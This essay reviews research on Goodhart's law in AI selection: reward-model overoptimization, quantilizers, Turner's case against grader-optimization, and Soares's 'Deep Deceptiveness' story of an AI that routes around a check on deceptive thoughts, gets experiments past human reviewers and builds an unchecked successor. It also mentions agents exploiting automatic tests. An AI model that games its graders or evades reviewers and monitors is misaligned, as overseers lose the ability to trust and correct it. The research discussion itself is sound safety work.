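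El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for options whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the average true value of the selected options rises as selection gets stricter, then levels off at about 0.9 if the average error is 0.1, or about 0.58 if the average error is 1. The second figure is not much better than the 0.5 of a random choice. With power-law errors, the average rises and then falls back towards 0.5, so very strict selection loses what moderate selection had gained. When true value and error are both normal, the correlation between M and G among the remaining options fades extremely slowly.

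The same paper derives a rough rule for how much selection is safe when errors have a thick tail. If M and G have a correlation of 0.9 across all options, keeping fewer than about half of them can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. A planner that picks one plan out of 100,000 is far more selective than any of these. The risk is smaller when true values also have a thick tail. If exceptionally good plans are more common than exceptionally large errors, a very high M is excellent evidence of a high G. Even when errors had the thicker tail, the harm in one of the paper's calculations began only when selection kept about one option in four million.

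These results assume that errors are unrelated to quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case without that assumption, in which the average true value of the selected options falls without limit as selection gets stricter. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so measuring the checker's average error or typical error size would not reveal the problem. But extreme errors are more common among worse options, so strict selection favors those options.

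*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines cases where error depends on true value. If both are normally distributed and true value varies more, the correlation between M and G among the selected options still fades as selection gets stricter, but their average true value keeps rising. The paper calls this outcome benign. In another example, errors have a thick tail and tend to be larger for options of lower value. Strict selection then drives true value to its minimum, and a thinner tail makes this happen faster. A company therefore cannot rely on thin tails if its checker's errors tend to be larger for worse plans.

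A check for harm probably has errors of this kind. If a plan saves 1 million and causes an accident that costs 500 million, a checker that misses the accident overrates the plan by 500 million. It can't make that mistake about a plan that causes no accident. In a discussion they describe as speculative, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when true value has a thick tail on the bad side and the measure has no thick tail, the error will inherit one.

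Another simulation in the paper modeled a program that recommends content and affects what its users want. The measure used to choose the program's settings underestimated how far users would become addicted to what they had already seen. Across 100,000 random settings, the correlation between the measure and the goal was 0.8, but the setting that scored highest on the measure had a true score of 986, while the best available was 56,539. The simulation is very simple, and the paper presents it as suggestive rather than compelling.

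### Reward models under selection

In the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, stronger selection first raised and then lowered the quality of answers. A large reward model with 6 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, stood in for people and labelled which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. The scores these smaller models gave kept rising even while quality fell.

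Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to these curves. R is the quality of the answers according to the large model, relative to where they started, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

- Picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how quickly stronger optimization erodes it. When picking the best of n, quality peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at d = α/β. The researchers chose the formula for this method using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

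Larger reward models had a smaller β, which means they held up better under optimization. More training data also helped, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Surprisingly, a larger language model did not exploit the reward model more. Quality peaked at almost the same divergence for the only two sizes tested.

Normally distributed random errors could not have caused the fall in quality, because with them higher scores always mean better answers on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers in the training data are usually better, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and selection may then favour answers far longer than people want. Collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model should help with such errors, but it would not remove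 regressional error. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers estimate that splitting the optimization into k rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, would improve final quality by βd log k.

The experiment left out the gap between the large model's judgements and what people want. It also did not cover adversarial Goodhart, because Gao and colleagues considered their GPT-3-series language models too weak to carry out adversarial strategies. They warned that their formulas might not hold for more capable models. The exploits in Terminal-Wrench show that newer agents can defeat automatic tests, at least when told to, so the 2022 curves may not predict well how those agents would treat a reward model.

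Later theoretical work gives another reason not to extrapolate from the curves. Developers penalize Kullback–Leibler divergence to keep a model close to its starting point. According to a 2024 result described by Majka and El-Mhamdi, if rewards have a heavy tail, some version of the model will always have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a low penalty and a low true reward. In the 2022 experiment, such a penalty affected quality in much the same way as stopping the training early.

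### Searching less hard

If strong selection finds the checker's errors, the company could select less strongly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches AI alignment, announced one way to do this in *New paper* (2015). MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed replacing a planner that always takes the best option with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few per cent.

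A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option before any selection. At the chemical company this might be how likely an ordinary employee is to propose each plan. The quantilizer ranks the options by its objective, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and picks one of the remaining options at random, weighted by their base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary optimizer.

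Keeping a fraction q of the distribution makes each remaining option at most 1/q times as likely as before. If hidden harm is never negative, the expected harm from using the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from choosing from the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can multiply the expected harm by at most 10, and one with q = 0.01 by at most 100. The bound holds even if nobody knows which options have the hidden harm.

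Suppose the company picks at random from the top 1 per cent of the plans the checker accepts (q = 0.01). About 1 in 10,000 accepted plans is a false pass, so the risk of picking one is at most about 0.0001/0.01, or 1 per cent. The risk reaches that limit in this example because the false passes save the most and are all in the top 1 per cent. It stays the same however many plans the planner compares, whereas an ordinary planner comparing 100,000 plans is almost certain to pick a false pass.

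The quantilizer still depends on the checker. Without it, every plan in the top 1 per cent would be harmful, so the quantilizer would always choose a harmful one. The total risk also grows with each use. If the company chooses a new plan this way on each of 100 days, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one plan is harmful is nearly two in three.

A quantilizer loses more performance when the very best plans are much better than the other good ones. If savings are spread evenly between nothing and $100,000, picking at random from the top 1 per cent saves $99,500 on average, so the company loses almost nothing. But suppose one harmless plan in 10,000 saves $10 million and no other saves more than $100,000. If there were no false passes, a planner comparing 100,000 plans would almost certainly find and choose one of the $10 million plans. The quantilizer would choose one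 only about 1 per cent of the time, because the limit of 1/q applies to rare successes as well as to rare disasters.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that when an option can be far worse than its score suggests but not far better, quantilization gives the best guarantee of any method that limits the worst case. This condition fits a check that misses harms. Penalizing unusual actions in the score and choosing the top-scoring action gives no such protection when there is a continuous range of actions, because the system may choose a single action with enormous hidden harm. If options can be far better than their scores suggest but only a limited amount worse, either plain imitation or full optimization gives a better guarantee than quantilization. If the error has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

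Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary optimizer made it lean until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the optimizers by the true score on all three tasks. They did clearly better than imitation of human demonstrations only on the hopping task, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, and the theoretical guarantee applied only to one of these, a pinball game. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on samples of human play, so they only approximated the method in the theorems.

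Someone has to supply a base distribution that is safe on average, and Thomas and Uminsky point out that the method is sensitive to how well people understand what a safe one looks like. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer at all is an open problem. Demski and Garrabrant write that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep the method when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI is more hopeful about one such case in its announcement, saying that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if its base distribution made that step very unlikely.

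Demski and Garrabrant also worry that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk increases, until the system fails, possibly without warning. If the chemical company lowered q from 0.01 to 0.001, its managers would see larger savings on most days, but the risk of choosing a harmful plan would rise from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

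## When the verdict itself is the goal

The planner at the chemical company has so far pursued savings, and the checker has limited how it could get them. The company could instead build a planner whose goal is a high rating from the checker. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, calls this grader-optimization and argued against it in three essays in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker. Some proposals for safe AI have an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which scores them. The actor is a grader-optimizer if the grader's output is the main or only thing it tries to increase.

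### What the planner is trying to get

Suppose the evaluator's ratings normally run from 0 to 10. One plan recycles the solvent and gets a 7. Another does nothing useful, but an odd string of symbols in its text makes the evaluator return 1,000. A planner that wants savings, and whose evaluator can only veto plans, has no reason to choose the useless plan. A grader-optimizer would choose it over every other plan because of its rating. More generally, a grader-optimizer can benefit from any large error in a plan's favour, whereas the planner limited by a veto benefits only when the evaluator wrongly approves a plan that saves money.

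A person can use evaluations to plan without being a grader-optimizer. Turner might think of five ways to spend the day with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. His goal is a fun day, and he uses the ratings only to estimate which plan will lead to one. He would be a grader-optimizer if his sole goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun. He would then welcome a dull plan that tricked him into rating it highly.

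*Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner's second essay, describes two versions of a man named Bill, only the second of whom is a grader-optimizer. The first Bill wants to recover diamonds that have disappeared from his workshop, and he decides what to do, and how long to think about it, by what is likely to get them back. The second Bill has only ever wanted to believe that he has diamonds, so he studies psychology and neuroscience to learn how to delude himself.

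The term describes what a trained system is trying to do, which can differ from what its trainers rewarded. If people reward a robot whenever it touches a diamond, the rewards change its network, but the resulting robot may pursue diamonds without caring about rewards. The term can also apply when nobody can physically tamper with the grader. For example, a grader could be a rule that gives each plan the rating Albert Einstein would have given it after some thought. Nobody can tamper with Einstein now, but he might still have overrated some plans.

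### The argument against it

Turner's main example is an AI system that is supposed to make an enormous number of diamonds. Its designers build a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce, and they succeed in making an actor that wants highly rated plans. His argument that they won't get diamonds has roughly these premises:

1. The actor's goal is a high rating. It makes diamonds only if that is the way to get the highest rating.
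2. Any grader that people could realistically build gives some plans much higher ratings than they deserve.
3. A capable actor searching a large space of plans will find some of these.
4. At least one of the plans it finds has a higher rating than the best plan for making diamonds.

The actor will therefore choose a plan that fools the grader. Turner does not state the fourth premise separately, but the argument needs it, because an overrated plan does no harm if an honest one still ranks above it.

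Turner imagines a grader made up of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce in the next century. He argues that some long sequence of actions would impair their thinking and lead them to write down a huge number. Another grader predicts the state of the world in 100 years and counts the diamond crystals. The actor might exploit it with a plan that makes diamonds appear briefly at the 100-year mark, or with one whose consequences the grader predicts wrongly.

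The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent that chooses among four actions at each step has about a million possible ten-step plans and about a trillion twenty-step plans. Having so many options strengthens the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest-rated option to be overrated. Turner thinks grader-optimization makes the curse as strong as possible, because the actor uses all its intelligence to find the grader's errors.

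The designers therefore build a system with one computation directed at fooling the grader and another directed at preventing this. Turner compares the design to a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

He also thinks a simple goal would not make the problem easier. People know what it means to pick five flowers, but a system designed to get them to judge that it has picked five flowers could look for ways to corrupt their judgement. He takes this as a sign that the fault lies in the design rather than in a vague or complicated goal.

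Turner argues that wanting high evaluations for making diamonds is a different goal from wanting diamonds, not a slightly inaccurate version of it. He asks the reader to imagine two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. If both became superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, he expects that they would still make diamonds. He does not expect this of a superintelligent system whose goal is high evaluations.

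### The two children

In the first essay, a mother wants to change a son who has been goofing off at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first result value-child and the second evaluation-child.

Each day, evaluation-child runs possible plans through his mental model of his mother and adopts the one it rates highest. At first this makes him work as hard as value-child would. As he gets smarter, his model of her starts to reflect her crush on the gym teacher, which makes her overrate plans that keep him near the gym. He works a little less hard and spends more time there. Eventually he understands her judgement well enough to find that writing certain strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes the model return 10 million instead of the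 usual 8 or 9. He no longer has any reason to work, even though his goal hasn't changed.

Some readers doubted that value-child's mind could work differently, so the second essay describes his first day at school. His friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about it in maths class and learn less, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and starts walking away. He would rate this plan as hard-working, but that rating is only a by-product of his trying to work hard.

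Value-child can still make terrible mistakes. The commenter tailcalled suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, and die after asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen. He claims only that value-child does not search for plans that he will wrongly rate highly.

### Whether a better grader would be enough

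Turner's critics suggested that his argument might apply only to simple graders that never change. A grader could average over a billion patterns, so that no single one mattered much, and its designers could keep updating it. It could also lower the ratings of plans that seem suspicious and read the reasoning behind them. A plan that consists only of synthesizing a certain DNA sequence and releasing it in a pond is very hard to judge, but the actor's reasoning might reveal what the DNA is for. And a grader could reject any plan that would make the actor more capable without improving the grader to match.

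Turner doubts that a grader would stay secure if it and the actor were made more intelligent together. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but he argues that this advantage disappears when the actor uses its knowledge of how the grader works to design plans to defeat it. He is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident that this holds even for a grader somewhat smarter than the actor.

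These figures are personal judgements, not calculated estimates. They are consistent with results from current systems. For instance, both detectors that Belenky and colleagues tested missed a substantial share of the exploits. This supports the second premise for today's graders, but it gives little evidence of how a far stronger grader would do.

The fourth premise leaves designers more room, because a grader can have many errors and still be safe. If the best honest plan gets a 9 and the highest-rated bad plan gets an 8, even a perfect search chooses the honest one. But in a rich domain, the grader must rate every bad plan the actor could think of below the best honest one, and one huge error is enough to make it unsafe. Capping the ratings would not solve the problem. A cap of 10 would lower the rating of the plan with the odd symbols from 1,000 to 10, but it would still tie with the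 best honest plans, and Turner expects many bad plans to reach the cap.

The argument also has exceptions. One correspondent described a grader that gives a score of 1 for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 for anything else. An actor that maximizes this score chews the gum that way. Turner accepted the point, which he said Evan Hubinger had made in similar form months earlier, and narrowed his claim to plans that do what the designers want but which they could not have specified themselves. The gum grader is a list of permitted behaviors with one entry, and like other such lists, it is safe because it rules out new ideas.

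The number of available actions also matters. Turner expects little trouble of this kind from an actor that can choose among only a few actions, but he thinks a smart actor that can write three paragraphs of English would find seriously misleading ones. This would be a problem for one family of proposals, in which an AI system chooses each action for the approval a human overseer would give it. He wants researchers to abandon any scheme that motivates an agent to get high outputs from a grader, rather than try to rescue it with more or smarter graders.

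The second and third premises are plausible for a capable actor in a rich domain, but nobody has proved them, and they fail where people can list the good plans in advance. The fourth depends on the size of the grader's worst errors, which designers would find hard to measure because they cannot examine every plan.

### Values that guide a search

Turner's alternative is to train an agent that values diamonds. In his third essay, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, he defines a value as an influence on a person's or agent's decisions in a certain range of situations. He also calls this a shard, and he developed shard theory with Quintin Pope. Introducing an interview with Pope, Filan (2023) asks whether superhuman AI will be a ruthless optimizer or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

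A person's fondness for candy might consist of thousands of small rules learned from experience. One makes him reach for candy when he sees it, another makes him plan to get some if he is hungry and has the chance, and a third makes him salivate when he hears the word. He would still value candy without the salivation rule. Turner argues that talk of maximizing such a value is mistaken, because the rules need not produce a number to maximize. Someone who searched for whatever made the rules respond most strongly would probably find some bizarre stimulus instead of a future with plenty of candy.

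This is why he thinks values do not have to be robust to every possible input. An actor can seek out a grader's errors wherever they are, but a value only has to work in the situations where the agent makes its decisions. For example, one student might care a little more about grades and another a little more about learning, and both would probably do well in school.

Turner also describes a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself and isn't there already, he can stay away from the house. A similar flaw in a grader would be much more dangerous, since a grader-optimizer would seek out the situation that triggered it. However, Charles Foster, who commented on drafts of the essays, pointed out that if values depend on the situation, a good value may fail to operate in a new situation where people need it.

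Turner's appendix outlines a program for an agent of this kind. It starts with an empty plan and generates five possible changes at a time. It adopts a change if the new plan gets a higher value from its "diamond shard", the part that responds to predicted diamonds. It stops when it finds no further improvement. Critics asked why this was not grader-optimization, since the program searches for plans that score highly on an internal evaluator.

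Suppose the agent is offered a plan to study its own diamond shard and trigger an arithmetic error that makes the shard output infinity. The agent predicts that the plan would produce no diamonds, so it rejects the plan. An agent that wanted a high output from the shard would accept it.

However, like any search that ranks plans by an imperfect estimate, Turner's program could adopt a plan whose consequences it predicted wrongly. Turner accepts this, but he thinks the errors stay fairly small when an agent considers an ordinary range of plans and isn't looking for ones that fool it. For example, if he is grumpy while considering the best of three research projects, he may choose a worse one, but he doesn't expect that mistake to be fatal.

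### Avoiding one's own blind spots

An agent that understands how its evaluator can fail has a reason to avoid searches that are likely to fool it. Suppose an agent that values diamonds considers imagining, in detail, a superintelligence that would try to persuade it to adopt some plan. The agent predicts that the superintelligence might succeed even if the plan produced no diamonds, so it works on improving how it makes diamonds instead.

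Turner quotes a more formal version of the argument by Vivek Hebbar. Let U be what the agent ultimately wants, and let Eval be its imperfect method of estimating U. The agent considers a plan to search very widely and do whatever Eval rates highest. When it uses Eval to rate this plan, it can predict that the search would probably find something that scores high on Eval and low on U, so it gives the plan a low rating. By the same reasoning, the agent would replace Eval with a method that estimated U better. Turner likes the argument but doubts that people have an ideal U separate from their various values. He thinks those values can be enough to make people cautious.

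A planner at the chemical company could reason in the same way. Suppose it cares about the real results of its plans, and it knows that about 1 plan in 10,000 is harmful but would wrongly be ranked first, and that carrying out such a plan would cost $50 million. If it compares 100 plans, it expects the best harmless one to save $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of choosing a harmful one, so its expected gain is about $490,000. If it compares 100,000 plans, the best harmless one might save $2 million, but it will almost certainly choose a harmful one and lose $50 million, so it would do better to stop at 100. A grader-optimizer with the same knowledge would compare all 100,000, because a larger search finds plans with higher ratings.

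The planner can only do this calculation if it knows roughly how often it makes such mistakes. If it thought the rate was 1 in 100 million, it would choose the larger search and cause the accident. Choosing the smaller search also means giving up the extra million that the best harmless plan would have saved. And considering only three plans isn't necessarily safe, because the agent has not drawn them at random, and the process that suggested them may already have favoured plans that look better than they are.

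This kind of caution doesn't always protect people. They usually consider a few plans at a time and don't want to deceive themselves, but some still join cults or adopt destructive ideologies. Turner conceded to another commenter, Wei Dai, that humans sometimes fall for ideas that exploit flaws in their judgement, though he attributes most of these cases to other people who deliberately make the ideas persuasive. Even so, an AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across many dangerous ideas without anyone's help.

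An agent's values can also exploit each other. In Turner's example, a person's desire for luxury leads them to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how the purchase will stimulate the economy and so help people. Their altruism then favours the purchase, even though the only purpose of the economic argument was to win its support. Altruism is acting here as an internal check, and the desire for luxury has got it to approve a plan it should reject. Turner compares this to motivated reasoning. He predicts that it will disappear once an agent is smart enough for its values to reach an agreement, but no such agent exists yet.

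In the third essay, Turner also imagines the AI safety researcher Nate Soares objecting that becoming smarter looks much like considering more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner answers that an agent that values diamonds would not want to become "smart" in a way that left it deluded, and would avoid this if it could predict the result. But not wanting a bad result isn't enough to avoid it. If people could edit their own brains, many would probably damage them by accident, though hardly anyone would want to.

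### Comparing wrong values with wrong graders

None of these objections gives a grader-optimizer a reason to prefer diamonds to a high rating, so Turner's first premise still holds. The premise applies to an agent that already aims for a high rating, and Turner does not claim that training with rewards usually produces such an agent. The premise is a reason to prefer an agent with values only if designers can give it suitable ones.

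In the story of the two children, the mother succeeds in producing value-child, but critics asked how. She might instead have produced a child who values difficult challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, trainers who mistook a picture of diamonds for real ones might reward an AI system for holding the picture in front of its camera, and the system might come to value pictures of diamonds. Or it might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and later cover the world in quartz. Neither system would need to fool a grader to cause a disaster. These critics think the risk that an actor fools its grader should be compared with the risk that an agent learns the wrong values.

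Turner replies that values can be somewhat wrong without disaster, as with the people who prefer pink or white diamonds. Turner also argues that the designers of a grader-optimizer have to instil the goal of getting high ratings, and that this training could go wrong too. So they face the same difficulty as designers who instil values, and they also need a grader that the actor can't fool.

The second reply works if the two goals are equally hard to instil. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but suppose designers have an 80 per cent chance of instilling either goal, and a grader has a 50 per cent chance of withstanding the actor. The agent with values then has an 80 per cent chance of success, and the grader-optimizer has a 40 per cent chance. If designers had only a 30 per cent chance of instilling the right values, however, the grader-optimizer would be the better choice.

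Critics argued that the extra difficulty might be small. Trainers who want to instil the right values need a good way to judge behaviour during training, or they will reward the picture of diamonds. Much of the work of building a reliable grader may therefore be needed either way. If people do not yet know whether they want diamonds or sapphires, a grader can also give high ratings to plans that help them find out, whereas designers who instil a value directly have to choose first.

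A grader used only in training has an easier job, because it has to judge only the behaviour that actually occurs in training, not every plan that a capable actor could invent to fool it. Turner does not object to using a grader this way to make an agent care about diamonds. Another essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, argues that it is easy to describe plausible courses of training that do not need a perfectly reliable objective. Turner proposes taking a model that has already had general training and rewarding it when it collects diamonds, though he admits that this leaves real questions open.

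The other main objection is that giving the agent values only replaces the conflict between actor and grader with a less visible one between the agent and its programmer. In a footnote to the third essay, an unnamed correspondent argues that people can regard the agent's values as errors, even though the agent cannot. To them, the agent is searching for plans that its values favour more than their own values do. If a programmer and an AI system have slightly different ideas of what a diamond is, the system may favour an ingenious new way of making diamonds that the programmer regards as a loophole.

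Turner replies that different values do not always conflict. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child is not searching for drinks that he would dislike. But he accepts that an AI system that valued paperclips would systematically choose plans that are bad for people who value love. Turner and his child can both have the drinks they want, while a powerful system with no interest in people might use up what they need. The danger of a mistake in an agent's values therefore depends on how much its plans leave for everyone else, as well as on the size of the mistake.

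Even an agent that values diamonds could face this problem when it tries to improve its methods. Suppose it finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities in the stones, and has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. With many factories, even a tiny saving per stone adds up, so the agent has a strong reason to consider borderline cases. Because it wants real diamonds, it also has a reason to be careful, and it might choose a process that avoids the question. But it has to use its own concept of a diamond to judge which cases are doubtful. If that concept differs from the programmers' in a way it hasn't noticed, it may not recognize that a case calls for care.

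## How permitted thoughts can add up to a forbidden result

The designers of an agent with its own values might still want to stop it from thinking in certain ways. They could add a check to its reasoning that cuts off any thought resembling the start of a deception, long before the agent has formed a plan. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares, whose objection Turner imagined, argues that such a check could stop every thought it was trained to recognise and still fail to prevent deception. He wrote the essay after talking to researchers at large AI companies who thought that simply training a system not to be deceptive had a decent chance of working.

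Soares mentions two well-known problems with that plan. The designers may lack tools that can pick out the beginnings of a deceptive thought, and training against what the tools detect may produce deception that they can't detect. He agrees that both are real, but thinks a deeper problem would remain even if both were solved. Deception interests him mainly as an example of this deeper problem, which could arise with other forbidden results.

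According to *AI deception*, researchers who write about deception by language models usually mean strategic behavior, which excludes answers that mislead only by accident. Philosophers dispute whether any of this behavior is genuine deception. Soares's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because the danger is that a system gets past its human reviewers when doing so serves its goal.

### A slow laboratory

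In Soares's story, an AI system is designing a microscopic organism and sends experiments to a laboratory run by people. Training gave the system a check that cuts off deceptive thoughts and the thoughts that lead to them, including thoughts about the people who review its instructions.

The system has a useful habit of simplifying its plans and looking for flaws in the simple version. When it does this to an unusually long batch of instructions, it notices that longer batches have had longer delays. The delays occur because people read the instructions and decide whether to reject them, but the check stops the system from considering this. Its memory also contains no rejections, because its designers left them out, following earlier research on making systems safe to interrupt. Extrapolating from the delays it remembers, the system estimates a more than 1 per cent chance that the new batch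 will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

The system starts working out which instructions cause delays and how to rephrase them, and the check stops it. Another part of the system, which handles stalled work, detects only that a promising line of thought has stopped. As a standard remedy, it translates the problem into an abstract network, like those the system uses for strategy games, and searches for a solution there. The check has never operated on such networks. The search finds a way to schedule the instructions that gets them past the reviewers, though no single thought along the way looked deceptive.

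The system then translates the solution back into its original terms to find out what it had been missing. It finds that it already had all the knowledge it needed, so it begins to investigate why some of its thoughts keep failing. A later reviewer of *Deep Deceptiveness* liked the point that a control mechanism can look like an error to the system, which gives the system a reason to correct the mechanism.

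Soares calls the story fanciful and does not expect a real system to think like this. He argues that any system capable of such work must organise its reasoning somehow, using methods that apply to many problems. A system with different methods would avoid this failure but have a different one.

### The central claim

"Deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts," Soares writes. Whether deceiving the reviewers would serve the system's goal depends on the goal, the reviewers and the laboratory. If it would, that fact stays true whatever the check forbids the system to think. A system that is good at learning and using facts will therefore tend to discover this one, perhaps in a form nobody would recognise as a thought about deception.

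The argument has three main premises:

1. The forbidden result would serve the system's goal better than anything permitted.
2. The habits of thought that could lead to it are useful for the system's ordinary work, so designers can't train them away without crippling the system.
3. The check judges thoughts one by one and recognises forbidden ones only in forms similar to those it met in training.

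As the system gets better at combining its habits, it becomes more likely to find a combination that produces the forbidden result without any thought that the check would stop. This resembles the search for a nearest unblocked strategy, except that the system searches through ways of thinking as well as plans.

### How much the system would gain

The first premise is stronger for some tasks than for others. Suppose each day of delay costs the chemical company $20,000 and a human review takes five days. A planner that got its plans past the reviewers without a proper reading would save $100,000 each time. If the review took an hour, it would save only about $800, and almost any honest way of saving time would be worth more. But faster reviews don't help with plans the reviewers would reject, because avoiding a proper review would gain the planner the whole value of the plan.

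In the laboratory story, the gain comes mostly from a mistake. The review means a wait and perhaps a rejected batch, but the system believes it is preventing a 200-year shutdown. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, saw the story as one of a system failing to understand the consequences of its actions. Soares disagreed. The check contributes to the mistake, though, because a system that could think about its reviewers would have had a much better explanation for the delays. Forbidding a topic can therefore make a system wrong about other things that depend on that topic.

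Xu also asked why the system would get round the check by translating its problem into a network, rather than by doing something far more mundane. Soares thought this was a fair question but didn't settle it. Some mundane options are honest, such as asking the laboratory staff about the delays or sending fewer experiments. The system does consider shortening the batch, but that would mean losing a lot of useful work. As with the bans on dumping solvent, the outcome depends on how much worse the best honest option is.

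### Whether designers can restrict useful habits

Soares's second premise is plausible for the habits in the story, because looking for flaws in a plan, investigating delays and trying a new approach when stuck are part of general problem solving. According to Soares, training a system to avoid obviously deceptive thoughts doesn't seriously hinder its work, but training it to avoid new combinations of useful thoughts would cripple it.

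Soares also explains why designers might get no warning. Training changes a system in small steps, and a habit such as translating problems into networks can develop gradually on thousands of harmless tasks. The system's behaviour may then change suddenly when it first applies the habit to its reviewers, even though the system itself has changed only gradually. Its apparent honesty while its abilities are limited is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave later. He compares this to people who would refuse to stab a hundred civilians but might still drop a nuclear bomb that kills tens of thousands.

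Designers could keep a habit and still restrict what the system does with it. One commenter suggested an internal evaluator that strongly marks down any plan involving deception, including plans to get the same benefit in a way that doesn't technically count. However the system reframed a problem, the evaluator would translate the resulting plan back and check from several angles whether it was deceptive. The system would then have no reason to look for a loophole, although it might still find one by accident.

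Another commenter replied that the system uses the same reasoning to learn biology and to find deceptive strategies, so there is no separate level for the evaluator to check. If the evaluator blocked every line of reasoning that might lead to deception, the system would know very little about people and be much less useful. A third commenter took Soares to mean that the evaluator must become more thorough as the system becomes more capable. That would require the system to apply all its abilities to staying honest, which is as hard as getting it to care about honesty.

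These replies make a fixed evaluator look inadequate for a system that keeps improving. They are less convincing if designers have tested the evaluator on the kinds of reasoning the system uses and the system's abilities don't change afterward.

### Checking thoughts one by one

A set of steps can have a property that no single step has. Suppose the fish in the river can survive 10,000 litres of hot water a day, and the checker rejects any single discharge above 1,000 litres. If the planner schedules forty discharges of 900 litres on the same day, the checker accepts each one, but together they kill the fish. The company can fix this by having the checker add up the day's discharges.

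Nobody knows of a similar sum for deception, so a check would have to recognise the combinations themselves. A system with 100 habits of thought can use three different ones in a row in 970,200 ways. A check trained on 10,000 of these sequences would have covered about 1 per cent of them. These figures overstate the difficulty, because many sequences are useless and a good check would generalise from some to others. But the number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of habits, and the system acquires new habits as it learns.

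The check in the story could have worked better if it had covered the translation as well as the individual thoughts. The network includes points that stand for the reviewers and numbers for how carefully each one tends to check, so anyone who knew what these stood for could see what the search was about. Soares anticipates this suggestion and replies that a check sensitive to such networks might damage the system's ability to play strategy games or route traffic, where the whole task is to find a path past an obstacle. The damage would be smaller if the check could identify which networks represented people, but the designers would have to solve the same problem again for every other format the system might use.

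Researchers can sometimes detect when a language model outputs a statement that it internally represents as false. Such a check tests for lies directly, so it doesn't have to recognise every line of reasoning that leads to one. This is useful against ordinary lying but would not help in the laboratory, where the system gets past its reviewers without making a false statement.

In an extreme case that Soares mentions in a footnote, the system decides that it isn't smart enough for a task and writes another AI system to do it. It leaves its check for deceptive thoughts out of the new system, and the new system is deceptive. The original system's check doesn't prevent this, because leaving something out of a program is not a deceptive thought.

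### Two ways out

Soares describes two ways to solve the problem. One is to build a system for which deception really wouldn't serve any of its goals, including the small goals it sets itself along the way. It could then safely reason at length about whether to deceive its operators, because the correct answer would be no.

Alternatively, the designers could ensure that the system never combines its habits in a way that lets it notice and exploit the usefulness of deception. Soares thinks people who expect honesty to be easy to train are relying on this. He argues that it requires understanding the system's thinking far more deeply than they suppose. The designers would probably have to approve each subject the system thinks about, and have it alert them whenever a clever new combination of ideas sharply raised its predicted chance of success. A large team who understood how it thought would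 then review each case.

This second approach also works against the purpose of the system. Its designers want it to discover useful truths and act on them, except for the truth that deceiving the designers would be to its advantage. But that truth is connected to many others that the system needs, such as how long laboratory work takes and what the laboratory's staff do. Soares wrote *Truth and Advantage* as notes on a draft of Holden Karnofsky's essay "AI safety seems hard to measure". He posted it a day after *Deep Deceptiveness* and noted that the two overlap.

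### Endorsed and imposed restrictions

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the system in the story was doomed from the start because it used all its intelligence to solve the design problem and none to be honest or helpful. He would want the system to desire honesty about as strongly as it desired to solve the problem. He would also want it to endorse its desire for honesty, meaning that it would want to keep the desire after thinking about it. Such a system would look for ways its plans might mislead people, be glad to find them early, and work on explaining itself more clearly.

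If such a system cared enough about honesty, deceiving its operators would no longer serve its goals as a whole. Byrnes's proposal is therefore a version of Soares's first way out that works by changing the system's goals.

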